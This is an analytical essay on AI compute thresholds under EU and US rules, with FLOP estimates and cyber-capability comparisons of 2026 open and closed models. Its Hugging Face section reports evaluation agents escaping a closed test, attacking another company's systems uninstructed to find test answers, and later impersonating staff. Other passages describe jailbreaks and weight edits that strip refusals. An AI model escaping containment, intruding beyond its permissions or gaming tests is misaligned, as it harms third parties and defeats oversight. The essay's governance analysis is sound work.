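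Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips, which gives a rough check on Astra's training compute. Astra's cluster was equivalent to about 250,000 of the older H100 chips, so if he meant H100s, a total near 10^27 is possible but one far above it is unlikely. With Astra, OpenAI returned to larger training runs after GPT-5, as Epoch AI had forecast in 2025.

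The thresholds probably captured Mythos Preview, judging by Anthropic's earlier models and its supply of chips. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of Claude Opus 4's training compute was already above the US threshold. Mythos Preview came out about a year later as Anthropic's most capable model, and developers usually make models more capable partly by using more compute.

Anthropic could easily have done a training run above the US threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Reaching the threshold in 90 days takes about 26,000 H100s running at half their peak speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 842,000 to 1.7 million. The run would have needed about 2% of that capacity, or 3% at the low end of the interval. OpenAI, with the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, would have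 needed 1.5%.

Finding enough chips in one place would not have been a problem either. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) calculates that the largest site of December 2025 could do that many in a month. Twenty such runs come to about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the site would have needed about a week to reach the US threshold. Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle has at one time been the largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

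A company with spare capacity doesn't necessarily use it on one model. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 while its total capacity was growing fourfold a year, and Epoch AI found that most research compute in 2024 went to experiments. But by 2026 the US threshold was such a small share of a leading developer's capacity that a flagship model trained with less compute than that would be surprising.

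| Model | Above 10^25 (inferred) | Above 10^26 (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | very likely | about even |
| Claude Mythos Preview | almost certain | very likely |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | almost certain | likely |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna | likely | unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra | almost certain | almost certain |

Terra and Luna are the most awkward cases. They are cheaper to run than Sol, and cheaper models tend to have fewer parameters and take less compute to train, yet OpenAI treats both as High in the same areas as Sol. If OpenAI distilled them from Sol, they may share Sol's classification in Europe regardless of their own training compute. The American order had no such rule, so it could have captured Sol and missed Luna.

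The US threshold was also becoming less selective. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that about 30 notable models would exceed it by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80. Astra would be one of them, but its compute total would not identify it as the one at the Critical level.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well several models could hack. It ran them as agents, which work on long tasks by themselves, and it had reduced their refusals and switched off the filters that protect its public products. OpenAI meant the test to be closed off from the internet, but the agents got out. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test, though nobody had told them to attack the company.

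The intrusion involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents obtained some private data before Hugging Face stopped them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model had carried it out, and OpenAI connected it to its own tests four days later. Because both companies reported on it, the incident is better documented than the 2025 espionage campaign, for which Anthropic was almost the only source.

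Two models matter here:

- GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released. Its system card is dated 9 July, and the break-in began on 11 July.
- An unreleased research model, which OpenAI describes as an internal prototype that it never intended to release. OpenAI deactivated it after the incident.

The unreleased model did most of the damage. Sol's agents repeated one of its attacks and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reports that OpenAI told reporters Astra was not involved. It also says that an experimental version of Astra had gained administrator control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI describes the July agents doing something very similar, so the newspaper may have confused the two.

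Sol is the first model in this history with all three kinds of danger sign: its developer classified it as High, a UK AI Security Institute test showed it sustaining long hacking operations, and it played a part in a real break-in.

The unreleased model was more capable than Sol, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as "comparable in scale". Scale could mean the number of parameters or the amount of compute. If it means compute, the model was probably above both thresholds, as Sol was, but officials could not have used any threshold to tell which of the two was more dangerous.

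A similar episode in October 2026 again showed that harm could occur during tests meant to measure danger. AI agents in an outside company's safety test probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, though they reached no private data.

### When the duties begin

A model can exceed the EU threshold without its developer having any duties under the AI Act, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on placing the model on the EU market. According to the law firm Weil's guide *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?*, this means supplying the model for the first time for use or distribution in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not the customer pays.

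A limited release can therefore count as placing a model on the market. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing. If any of them received it in the EU on commercial terms, Anthropic had probably placed it on the market there. If none did, the duties may not have applied to one of the most dangerous models of the year, however much compute Anthropic used to train it.

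Sol was presumably on the EU market by 11 July, since OpenAI released it worldwide. If so, the duties to assess its risks, secure it and report serious incidents applied during the break-in, though the Commission could not yet impose fines. This reasoning does not extend to the unreleased model, because OpenAI never supplied it to anybody.

Some lawyers think that keeping a model in-house does not put it out of reach. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, published by Lawfare, takes the Hugging Face incident as the starting point for an argument that the act may cover models that companies never release. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, tests the arguments on both sides for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. One of the readings that favour coverage, as Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* summarises it, runs roughly as follows:

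1. The act covers companies that put AI systems "into service", as well as those that place them on the market.
2. A company that makes a system available for its own use in the EU has put it into service.
3. If the system contains a general-purpose model, the act then covers the model too.

The first difficulty is that the act's scope refers to placing general-purpose models on the market and putting AI systems into service, so a developer can argue that the rules for models don't cover a model used only in-house. The second is that the act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Apollo Research accepts that this exemption covers both pre-training and later training.

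Even if the argument succeeds, it fits some unreleased models better than others. If a company's engineers in Dublin used an unreleased model every day to write software, that would look like putting a system into service, and it would be odd to exempt the model only because customers couldn't buy it. But OpenAI was still training and testing its prototype when the prototype attacked Hugging Face, which makes the case much closer to the exempt research. There is also no sign that OpenAI was using the prototype in the EU. The broader reading of the act would close a real gap, but it probably wouldn't cover a case like this one.

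The American order would have handled this better in one respect, because its reporting duty began with training. If the prototype was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, OpenAI would have had to report it whether or not it planned to release it.

Such a report probably would not have prevented the break-in. The Commerce Department's proposed rule called for quarterly notifications, but the agents went from their first unauthorised internet access to the attack in under seven weeks. A team at OpenAI saw some of this behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what it meant. OpenAI's managers had not yet recognised the danger, so the company could not have reported it.

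### What capture has achieved

The clearest result of the EU rules so far came on 29 August 2026, when the Commission's AI Office sent its first binding requests for information, 27 days after it gained its enforcement powers. A legal commentary on Mondaq describes two sets:

| Subject | Recipients |
|---|---|
| Safety, security, independent evaluations, and monitoring of models on the market | not public, but reportedly including developers of some of the most advanced models |
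| Copyright and summaries of training data | more than 30 companies that had not published a summary or joined informal talks with the office |

The copyright requests don't depend on compute, because every developer of a general-purpose model has copyright duties. The safety requests probably do, because the Commission can demand evidence of compliance with systemic-risk duties only from developers that have them, and most have them because of the 10^25 threshold. The threshold therefore seems to have given officials the legal right to ask the leading developers about safety. The Commission can fine a company that ignores a request or gives misleading answers, and the office can then evaluate the model itself.

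The subjects of the requests fit the Hugging Face incident well, and the requests went out three days after OpenAI published its full account, though they may have been in preparation long before. They came seven weeks after the break-in. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes a European association of small technology companies that called Europe's response to the attack "silence".

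Staff numbers may limit what the office can do with the answers. Soares reports that 38 of the office's 145 employees work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, but that depends on the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants active enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The office would then be using the thresholds as a first filter and ignoring most of the models they capture.

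The precautions around Mythos Preview and Astra are much harder to credit to the thresholds. Another commentary on Mondaq treats Anthropic's restricted release as an example of voluntary compliance with the EU's code of practice, which recommends measures such as staged access and vetted users. But Anthropic said it restricted the release to reduce misuse and allow time for defences to improve. OpenAI delayed Astra because of its own safety framework. Both companies might well have taken these precautions without any European law.

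The United States no longer had a federal compute threshold. Astra still went through a White House review, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that officials had asked for no changes to its safeguards. The review gave the government a look at the model, as the 2023 order would have, but it happened only because OpenAI agreed to it.

### The wrong place and the wrong moment

The unreleased model in the Hugging Face incident was probably above both thresholds, so lowering them would not have helped. The EU rules failed there because their duties start when a developer puts a model on the market, and the danger arose earlier, during training. Anyone could download DeepSeek-R1, but it was well below the EU threshold. A lower threshold or a designation could have brought it under the rules, but starting the duties earlier would not have.

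Some EU duties, such as notifying the Commission of a large training run, start early. But they apply only to a model's provider, and a company that never intends to supply the model can argue that it isn't one. A research model can also be more dangerous than the products developed alongside it, because it may not yet have the safety training and filters that customers' versions get.

Starting every duty at the training stage would fix this, but officials would then have more models to examine than public counts include. OpenAI began training several research models in May and June 2026 that it had no plans to release, and other large developers presumably do the same. Epoch AI's projection of about 30 models above the US threshold by 2027 leaves out models that companies never reveal. Officials would also have to examine models that were still changing, so a test result from one month might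 be out of date by the next.

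## Open-weight models of 2026: strong cyber capability near or below the EU line

Both thresholds probably captured the leading closed models of 2026, because training them took so much compute. Within months, Chinese developers released open-weight models that could do some of the same hacking. DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026. Z.ai (Zhipu AI) followed with GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August, and Moonshot AI said it would publish the weights of Kimi K3 at the end of July. At least some of these models seem to have taken less than 10^25 FLOP to train.

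### How close they came to the EU line

V4-Pro is remarkably close to the EU threshold. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's technical report, describes a mixture of experts with 1.6 trillion parameters. It uses 49 billion of them on each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives:

6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 97% of the threshold. The same rule shows how much text would take a model of this size to 10^25:

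10^25 ÷ (6 × 4.9 × 10^10) ≈ 3.4 × 10^13, or 34 trillion tokens

This estimate puts the pre-training of DeepSeek's V4-Pro about 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP below the EU threshold, a gap that one trillion more tokens would have closed. V4-Pro may have crossed the threshold anyway, because the estimate leaves out all training after pre-training. The gap is less than twice the upper estimate for that later training in R1.

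It is unclear how much of V4-Pro's later training counts toward the EU threshold. DeepSeek first used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and programming. It then had a single model write its own answers and trained it to match the specialists' probabilities for each token. The specialists' training compute need not count, because they served as teachers, but the European Commission might include it because they came from DeepSeek's own base model. DeepSeek also published a new version in August, which NVIDIA (2026) lists with the same 49 billion active parameters. Any extra training for that version would add to the total.

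The smaller V4-Flash is clearly below the EU threshold. It has 13 billion active parameters and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 32 trillion tokens, which took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the threshold. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash, when allowed to reason for longest, performs about as well as GPT-5.2 on reasoning tasks, though it does worse than V4-Pro on knowledge and on the hardest agentic tasks.

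For other models, active size alone gives a rough idea of how much text it would take to reach the threshold:

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 13 billion | 128 trillion |
| GLM-5.2 | at least 24 billion | at most 71 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 billion | 34 trillion |
| Mistral Large 4 | 49 billion | 34 trillion |

The figure for GLM-5.2 comes from its design, which Digital Applied (2026) describes as 753 billion parameters in 256 experts, with eight experts used on each token. Those eight hold about 3% of the parameters, or 24 billion, and the parts that every token passes through add more. If Z.ai used as much text as DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 would have needed more than 50 billion active parameters to cross the threshold, or about 7% of its total, compared with 3% for V4-Pro. It is therefore probably below the threshold,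 but this is inferred from its size, not calculated from its training data.

GLM-5.3 is probably below the threshold too. Z.ai announced that it kept GLM-5.2's base model and that "every gain comes from post-training" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives GLM-5.3 only 320 billion parameters, which doesn't fit with an unchanged base model, but the figure may refer to a smaller version. Enough post-training could still have pushed GLM-5.3 over the threshold.

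Kimi K3 could be on either side of the EU line, since a model with twice V4-Pro's active parameters would reach it with half as much text as V4-Pro would need. The American order's threshold of 10^26 operations would almost certainly have missed all of these models. V4-Pro's pre-training used less than a tenth of that, and a model with twice its active parameters would need about 170 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, about five times what DeepSeek used.

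### How far they trail in hacking

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers two kinds of test. The first consists of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. The easiest suit a technical person with little security knowledge, and the hardest usually need someone with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

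The second is a set of simulated networks. One has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack, which Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to finish. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests that month. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares models on several sets of hacking problems at once, using a statistical method that accounts for differences in difficulty between problems. Epoch AI and Anthropic later tested GLM-5.3.

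| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Gap between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, simulated network | worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | nearly 7 months |
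| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, combined | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, cyber index | leading closed models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic, browser exploits | Claude Mythos Preview | 4 months |

AISI's headline estimate is that open models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten for those released between January and September 2025. The estimate applies mainly to GLM-5.2, because V4-Pro was further behind on the simulated network. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on that network until the eleventh step and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could no longer follow a long plan.

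AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also have no defenders trying to stop the attack. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. GLM-5.2 caught up with models from February, but AISI warns that this doesn't show that open models will catch up as quickly with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps it had seen.

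Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Counted from its August release, that puts it level with the best closed models of January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's results put GLM-5.3 closer to the leading models. Anthropic used ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn each of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack. GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). The difference of six could easily be due to chance. On another Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution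 in 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none.

ExploitBench is also the best available guide to Kimi K3. CAISI scores it by how many intermediate steps towards an attack a model completes, not only by finished attacks:

| Model | CAISI's ExploitBench score |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% |

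Kimi K3 was therefore clearly ahead of GLM-5.2 on this benchmark, as CAISI reports, but behind the best closed models.

Scores on known flaws make models look better at finding flaws than they are, because models can remember the code from training. The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 open-source programs with deliberately added flaws, and found that remembered code had contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) adds that Irregular had seen the same thing in closed models, so memory doesn't necessarily favour GLM-5.3 in a comparison.

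Memory can't explain all of GLM-5.3's results. When Anthropic's researchers worked with the model to look for unknown flaws, it found several in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files from a visitor's computer. Irregular also ran it through 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents, and it completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models starting with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released eight months before GLM-5.3.

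The tests of GLM-5.3 suggest a lag of four to eight months. The four-month figure depends on one benchmark run by a competitor that opposes releasing such models, while Epoch AI's index is broader.

### What the comparisons say about danger

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 matched it on AISI's short tasks at all four difficulty levels, and probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. This is the strongest evidence so far of a dangerous model below the EU threshold, because it comes from a government institute's test. But OpenAI's classification was a precaution, and AISI did not report how the two models compare on the long network attack, where GLM-5.2 did worse.

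V4-Pro has no such match. The models closest to it were Claude models from late 2025, and Anthropic's ASL-3 classification doesn't cover hacking, so OpenAI's best model of the time is a better guide. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% of OpenAI's practice hacking challenges in November 2025, up from 27% for GPT-5 in August. It also reports OpenAI's warning that some upcoming models might reach High. V4-Pro may therefore be just short of the level OpenAI considers dangerous.

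The case against GLM-5.3 is stronger. Even on Epoch AI's less favourable estimate, it was level with the best closed models of early 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. If Anthropic's exploit results are a fair guide, it was close to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had refused to release generally. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks was one of the main reasons for restricting it.

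Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of what the model could do, and let only selected security partners use it during that time. This shows that the developer took the danger seriously, though it isn't a formal classification.

Neither AISI's nor CAISI's comparison includes Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral. It shows how large a model can be without reaching the EU threshold, but its size is not evidence that it can hack.

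### Why a fixed line captures less each year

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less training compute, through better model design, training data, and post-training methods. Epoch AI and others call this algorithmic progress. A threshold set at a fixed number of operations doesn't account for it, so the models below it become more capable each year.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the group that proposes banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP. If the yearly factor is r, the time it takes for a capability to become ten times cheaper is:

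years = log(10) ÷ log(r)

The table shows when a capability that first needed 10^26 FLOP in February 2026 would need only 10^25. It includes two rates between Barnett's extremes.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | March 2028 |
| 6 times | 15 months | May 2027 |
| 16 times | 10 months | December 2026 |
| 60 times | 7 months | September 2026 |

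At the slowest rate, officials would have two years to notice the problem and change the threshold, but at the fastest they would have about as long as open-weight models now take to catch up with closed ones.

The estimates differ so much partly because researchers can measure progress in different ways. They can measure how well models predict text, or use benchmarks of reasoning and programming, where scores have improved much faster since developers adopted reinforcement learning for reasoning. They can also compare the best models of each year, or look for the later model that matches an earlier one's score with the least training compute. Matching scores this way tends to give a faster rate, because the later model may have learned from the outputs of one that took more compute to train. A fast rate is therefore a poor measure of scientific progress, but officials need to know what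 developers can train below a threshold by any method.

GLM-5.2 gives a rough check on these rates. Suppose that it took 10^25 FLOP, which is probably too high, and that it really matched GPT-5.3-Codex, whose training compute is unknown:

| Assumed compute of the closed model | Implied yearly fall, with a 4-month lag | Implied yearly fall, with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 | 27 times | 7 times |
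| 10^26 | 1,000 times | 52 times |

Nobody thinks algorithms improve a thousandfold a year, so if GPT-5.3-Codex did take 10^26 FLOP, either Z.ai had some other advantage or the short tasks make GLM-5.2 look closer to GPT-5.3-Codex than it is. Z.ai could have concentrated on programming and hacking, for instance, while OpenAI trained a broader model. Unauthorised distillation is another possibility, though when Anthropic made accusations of this in February, it named DeepSeek and Moonshot AI but not Z.ai. The lower rates in the table fit the published estimates, and any of them would make a fixed threshold outdated within a year or two.

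Cyber capability can also improve suddenly. Z.ai went from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in two months without pre-training a new model, and GLM-5.3 succeeded at attacks on which GLM-5.2 had failed completely. An official who had tested GLM-5.2 in June and found it tolerable would have needed to test GLM-5.3 in August. There is no reason to expect a model's training compute to cross 10^25 FLOP just when the model becomes dangerous.

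One remedy would be to lower the threshold as methods improve. If methods improved at the slowest rate, the EU threshold would have had to fall about 19-fold, to 5 × 10^23 FLOP, to cover the same level of capability in August 2026 as it did in December 2023. That would capture Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 2024. If they improved by a factor of 6 a year, the threshold would have had to fall to about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, below the level at which the Commission normally considers a model general-purpose.

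The models trained with just over 10^25 FLOP in 2023 turned out to be harmless, so a sensible regulator would wait until models became dangerous, set the threshold just below the compute they used, and lower it from there. This would require knowing how much compute the first dangerous models took, which their developers no longer publish, and choosing a rate of reduction from a range of 3 to 60.

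The AI Act might also miss models like GLM-5.2 because its general standard for systemic risk rises as the leading models improve. A model that stays half a year behind them might never meet that standard, even if it can do things that were alarming half a year earlier. Developers can also stay under the fixed compute threshold more easily each year.

### Whether a model that lags is dangerous

Supporters of open-weight releases can accept most of this and still argue that the missed models matter little, because the best closed models are improving too. The leading score on Epoch AI's general capability index has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, and Epoch AI found that open models trailed by an average of 8 points in 2026. When a model with GLM-5.2's hacking skill became available to everyone, companies could already use a better one to protect themselves.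 AISI likewise describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

Open models also help defenders directly. Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, in software such as the Linux kernel. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on American models had stopped them from helping. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, arguing that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions.

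This argument is strong for organisations that update their software quickly and can afford good security staff, but much weaker for everyone else. OpenAI's release of a better model does not make a hospital with ten-year-old computers safer. Papadatos, a critic of such releases whom The Next Web also quotes, points out that hospitals can't change their methods in a week as ransomware gangs can.

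The lag also doesn't measure how long the danger lasts. A company that finds criminals using its closed model can ban them, add filters, or withdraw the model. Once it has published the weights, it can do none of these things, because other people have copies and can run them on a few chips, even if training took 10,000 or more. Barnett notes that the weights of the largest open models, at around a terabyte, fit on a cheap hard disk, and that no government could verify that everyone had deleted them.

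Safeguards do little to limit misuse of these models. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests in CAISI's tests, even when the testers used a known jailbreak. But when they asked it to develop attacks step by step without stating a malicious purpose, it refused none of the ten tasks. Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals by altering its weights, and the model kept most of its normal abilities. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model after release.

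These models are also cheap to run. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attack on its simulated network costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Someone could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, and the repeated attempts would help with steps that it sometimes fails.

On balance, a lag of four to eight months reduces the danger from open-weight models but doesn't remove it. The lag helps most if defenders use the time, and a two-week delay like Z.ai's adds very little. Ignoring these models in a rule because stronger ones exist would make sense only if defenders had already finished their work.

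### Known misuse

No public report has clearly linked V4-Pro, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 or Mistral Large 4 to a real attack. The closest case is an automated attack on Taiwan's government, which the security company Dream described in August 2026. Axios reports that the attackers used open-source AI agents, but doesn't name the model. An agent's software can be open-source even if the model it uses is closed, so the case may not involve an open-weight model.

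The lack of incidents is only mildly reassuring. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for less than two months when Anthropic's findings appeared, and misuse of an open-weight model is harder to trace. Anthropic discovered the 2025 espionage campaign because the attackers used Claude through Anthropic's own service. If they had downloaded GLM-5.3 and run it on their own computers, Z.ai would have had no record of their requests.

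## Whether other triggers would have caught the same models

Lawmakers did not have to choose a fixed number of operations. They could have let the threshold move with the largest training runs, treated reasoning models separately, tested what models can do, or regulated companies instead of models. Four models from the earlier cases allow a rough comparison:

- Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train and has shown no special danger.
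- DeepSeek-R1 took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. It came close to the best models of January 2025, but nobody has shown that it was dangerous.
- GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI classified it as high for biology, as a precaution.
- GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model of June 2026, probably took less than 10^25 FLOP. It matched GPT-5.3-Codex on the UK AI Security Institute's short hacking tasks.

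A good trigger would capture GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 and leave out Llama 3.1 405B. Capturing R1 would have been a sensible precaution because the model was very capable and had weak safeguards, but missing it would not be a clear failure. The EU threshold wrongly captures Llama and probably misses GLM-5.2. The US threshold leaves out Llama but also misses GLM-5.2, and GPT-5 could be on either side of it.

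### A higher or moving compute threshold

The main reason to raise the EU threshold is to save officials' time. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that a compute threshold that nobody updates will cover more and more companies and draw officials away from the most serious risks. They want to replace compute thresholds, but a supporter of thresholds could accept their warning and raise the threshold instead.

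A threshold that leaves out Llama 3.1 405B would have to be above 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-5 might fall on either side of it, and GLM-5.2 would be further below it than it is below the current threshold.

A threshold could also move automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the largest known training run. This would keep the number of captured models manageable without a new decision every year. But it would have captured Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of its day, and narrowly missed R1, which took slightly less than a tenth of the compute estimated for Llama and GPT-4o. By August 2025 the largest known run was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would have put the threshold at 5 × 10^25. GPT-5 could again have been on either side, and GLM-5.2 would have been far below. The moving threshold would have done no better than the fixed one on these four models.

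A cost test is another way to make the compute threshold move, because the threshold rises as compute gets cheaper. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, a requirement that training compute cost at least $100 million was added to SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, because critics expected falling prices to bring many ordinary models above 10^26 FLOP. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and it buys more each year.

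All these versions shift coverage away from efficiently trained models just as those models become more capable. Their supporters can reply that the clearest dangers of 2026 came from flagship models such as GPT-6 Astra, which even a much higher threshold would have captured. The California Legislature accepted this trade-off in the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which state that models behind the leading ones may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that more legislation may be needed then. GLM-5.2's results suggest that this time has come for hacking. A higher threshold is defensible only if some other rule covers the models it drops.

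Changing the number also doesn't settle what developers should count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether compute should count twice when a training run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, and how to count a model that keeps learning after release. They also imagine a developer who uses a captured model to discover a much more efficient design, then trains a new model with that design below the threshold. Legislators could answer these questions, but states might answer them differently, and a developer close to the threshold, as DeepSeek was with V4-Pro, would have a reason to argue for the lowest count.

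One of their criticisms is that a threshold based on training compute, which they define as the compute used before reinforcement learning, ignores later training. But the EU guidelines and the new state laws count reinforcement learning, so the objection applies only to the extent that reinforcement learning improves a model more per operation than pre-training does.

### A lower threshold for reasoning models

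Ord suggests two thresholds. One would cover any model with more than 10^26 FLOP of pre-training. A lower one, perhaps 10^24, would cover only models whose later training lets them make good use of a lot of inference-time compute. He reasons that such models can perform like models trained with much more compute.

This rule sorts the four models well. It leaves out Llama 3.1 405B, which had no training of this kind and was below 10^26. It captures R1, which meets both conditions of the lower threshold, and GPT-5, unless OpenAI used implausibly little pre-training. It probably captures GLM-5.2 too. That model has at least 24 billion active parameters, so it would have passed 10^24 after at most 7 trillion tokens, about a fifth of what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. Its ability to keep working through long tasks makes it almost certain that Z.ai also trained it to reason at length.

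The result would differ slightly in Europe, where the rules would still capture Llama if the Commission added the lower threshold but kept 10^25 for all other models.

Ord acknowledges that a second threshold would add complexity and make the rule less clear, when clarity is its main attraction. A 10^24 FLOP threshold would also reach many smaller companies, because that much compute cost only about $700,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices. It would capture gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could not raise to its "high" capability level even with deliberate fine-tuning. It might also capture the 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, because the base model probably took more than 10^24 FLOP to train.

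It is unclear who would then be responsible for that distilled model. Alibaba made the base model, and DeepSeek trained it on R1's reasoning, but with too little compute to count as the distilled model's developer under the EU's one-third rule. A company could exploit this gap by publishing a base model and leaving others to add the reasoning training. Many other companies could afford the training that turned V3 into R1.

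The best reply is that the lower threshold need not trigger the full set of duties. A developer above it could be required to notify officials and run a few dangerous-capability tests, with heavier duties only if the results were worrying. This would keep the burden of false alarms low, but somebody would still have to check the tests for a large number of models. By 2026 training for long reasoning was so common that the second condition excluded few new language models, so in practice the rule would come close to a general threshold of 10^24.

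### Testing what a model can do

The compute thresholds were meant to approximate capability, so a natural alternative is to test capability directly. Ord suggests that regulators could rely more on evaluations of specific tasks, run with large inference budgets. He notes that the AI Act allows this but California's law does not.

Annex XIII of the act lists the factors that the Commission should consider before designating a model under Article 51. They include the model's size, training data, compute, benchmark results and level of autonomy, and how many people and businesses use it. The Commission therefore doesn't have to rely on one test or wait for the developer to admit that a model is dangerous.

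Whether the four models would qualify depends on what the tests measure. The act's own standard is that a model must match the most advanced models. Under that standard, R1 would probably have qualified at its release, and Llama 3.1 405B possibly would have too. GPT-5 would qualify easily. It is doubtful that GLM-5.2 would, because it trailed the best closed models by several months.

A fixed standard of danger, such as the ability to break into a defended network, would give different results. Llama 3.1 405B would not be captured, judging only by Meta's own experiment. R1 probably would not be either, for lack of evidence that its help was especially useful. GPT-5 would be captured if officials accepted OpenAI's precautionary classification, and GLM-5.2 would be captured for its hacking ability if the standard were set at GPT-5.3-Codex's level.

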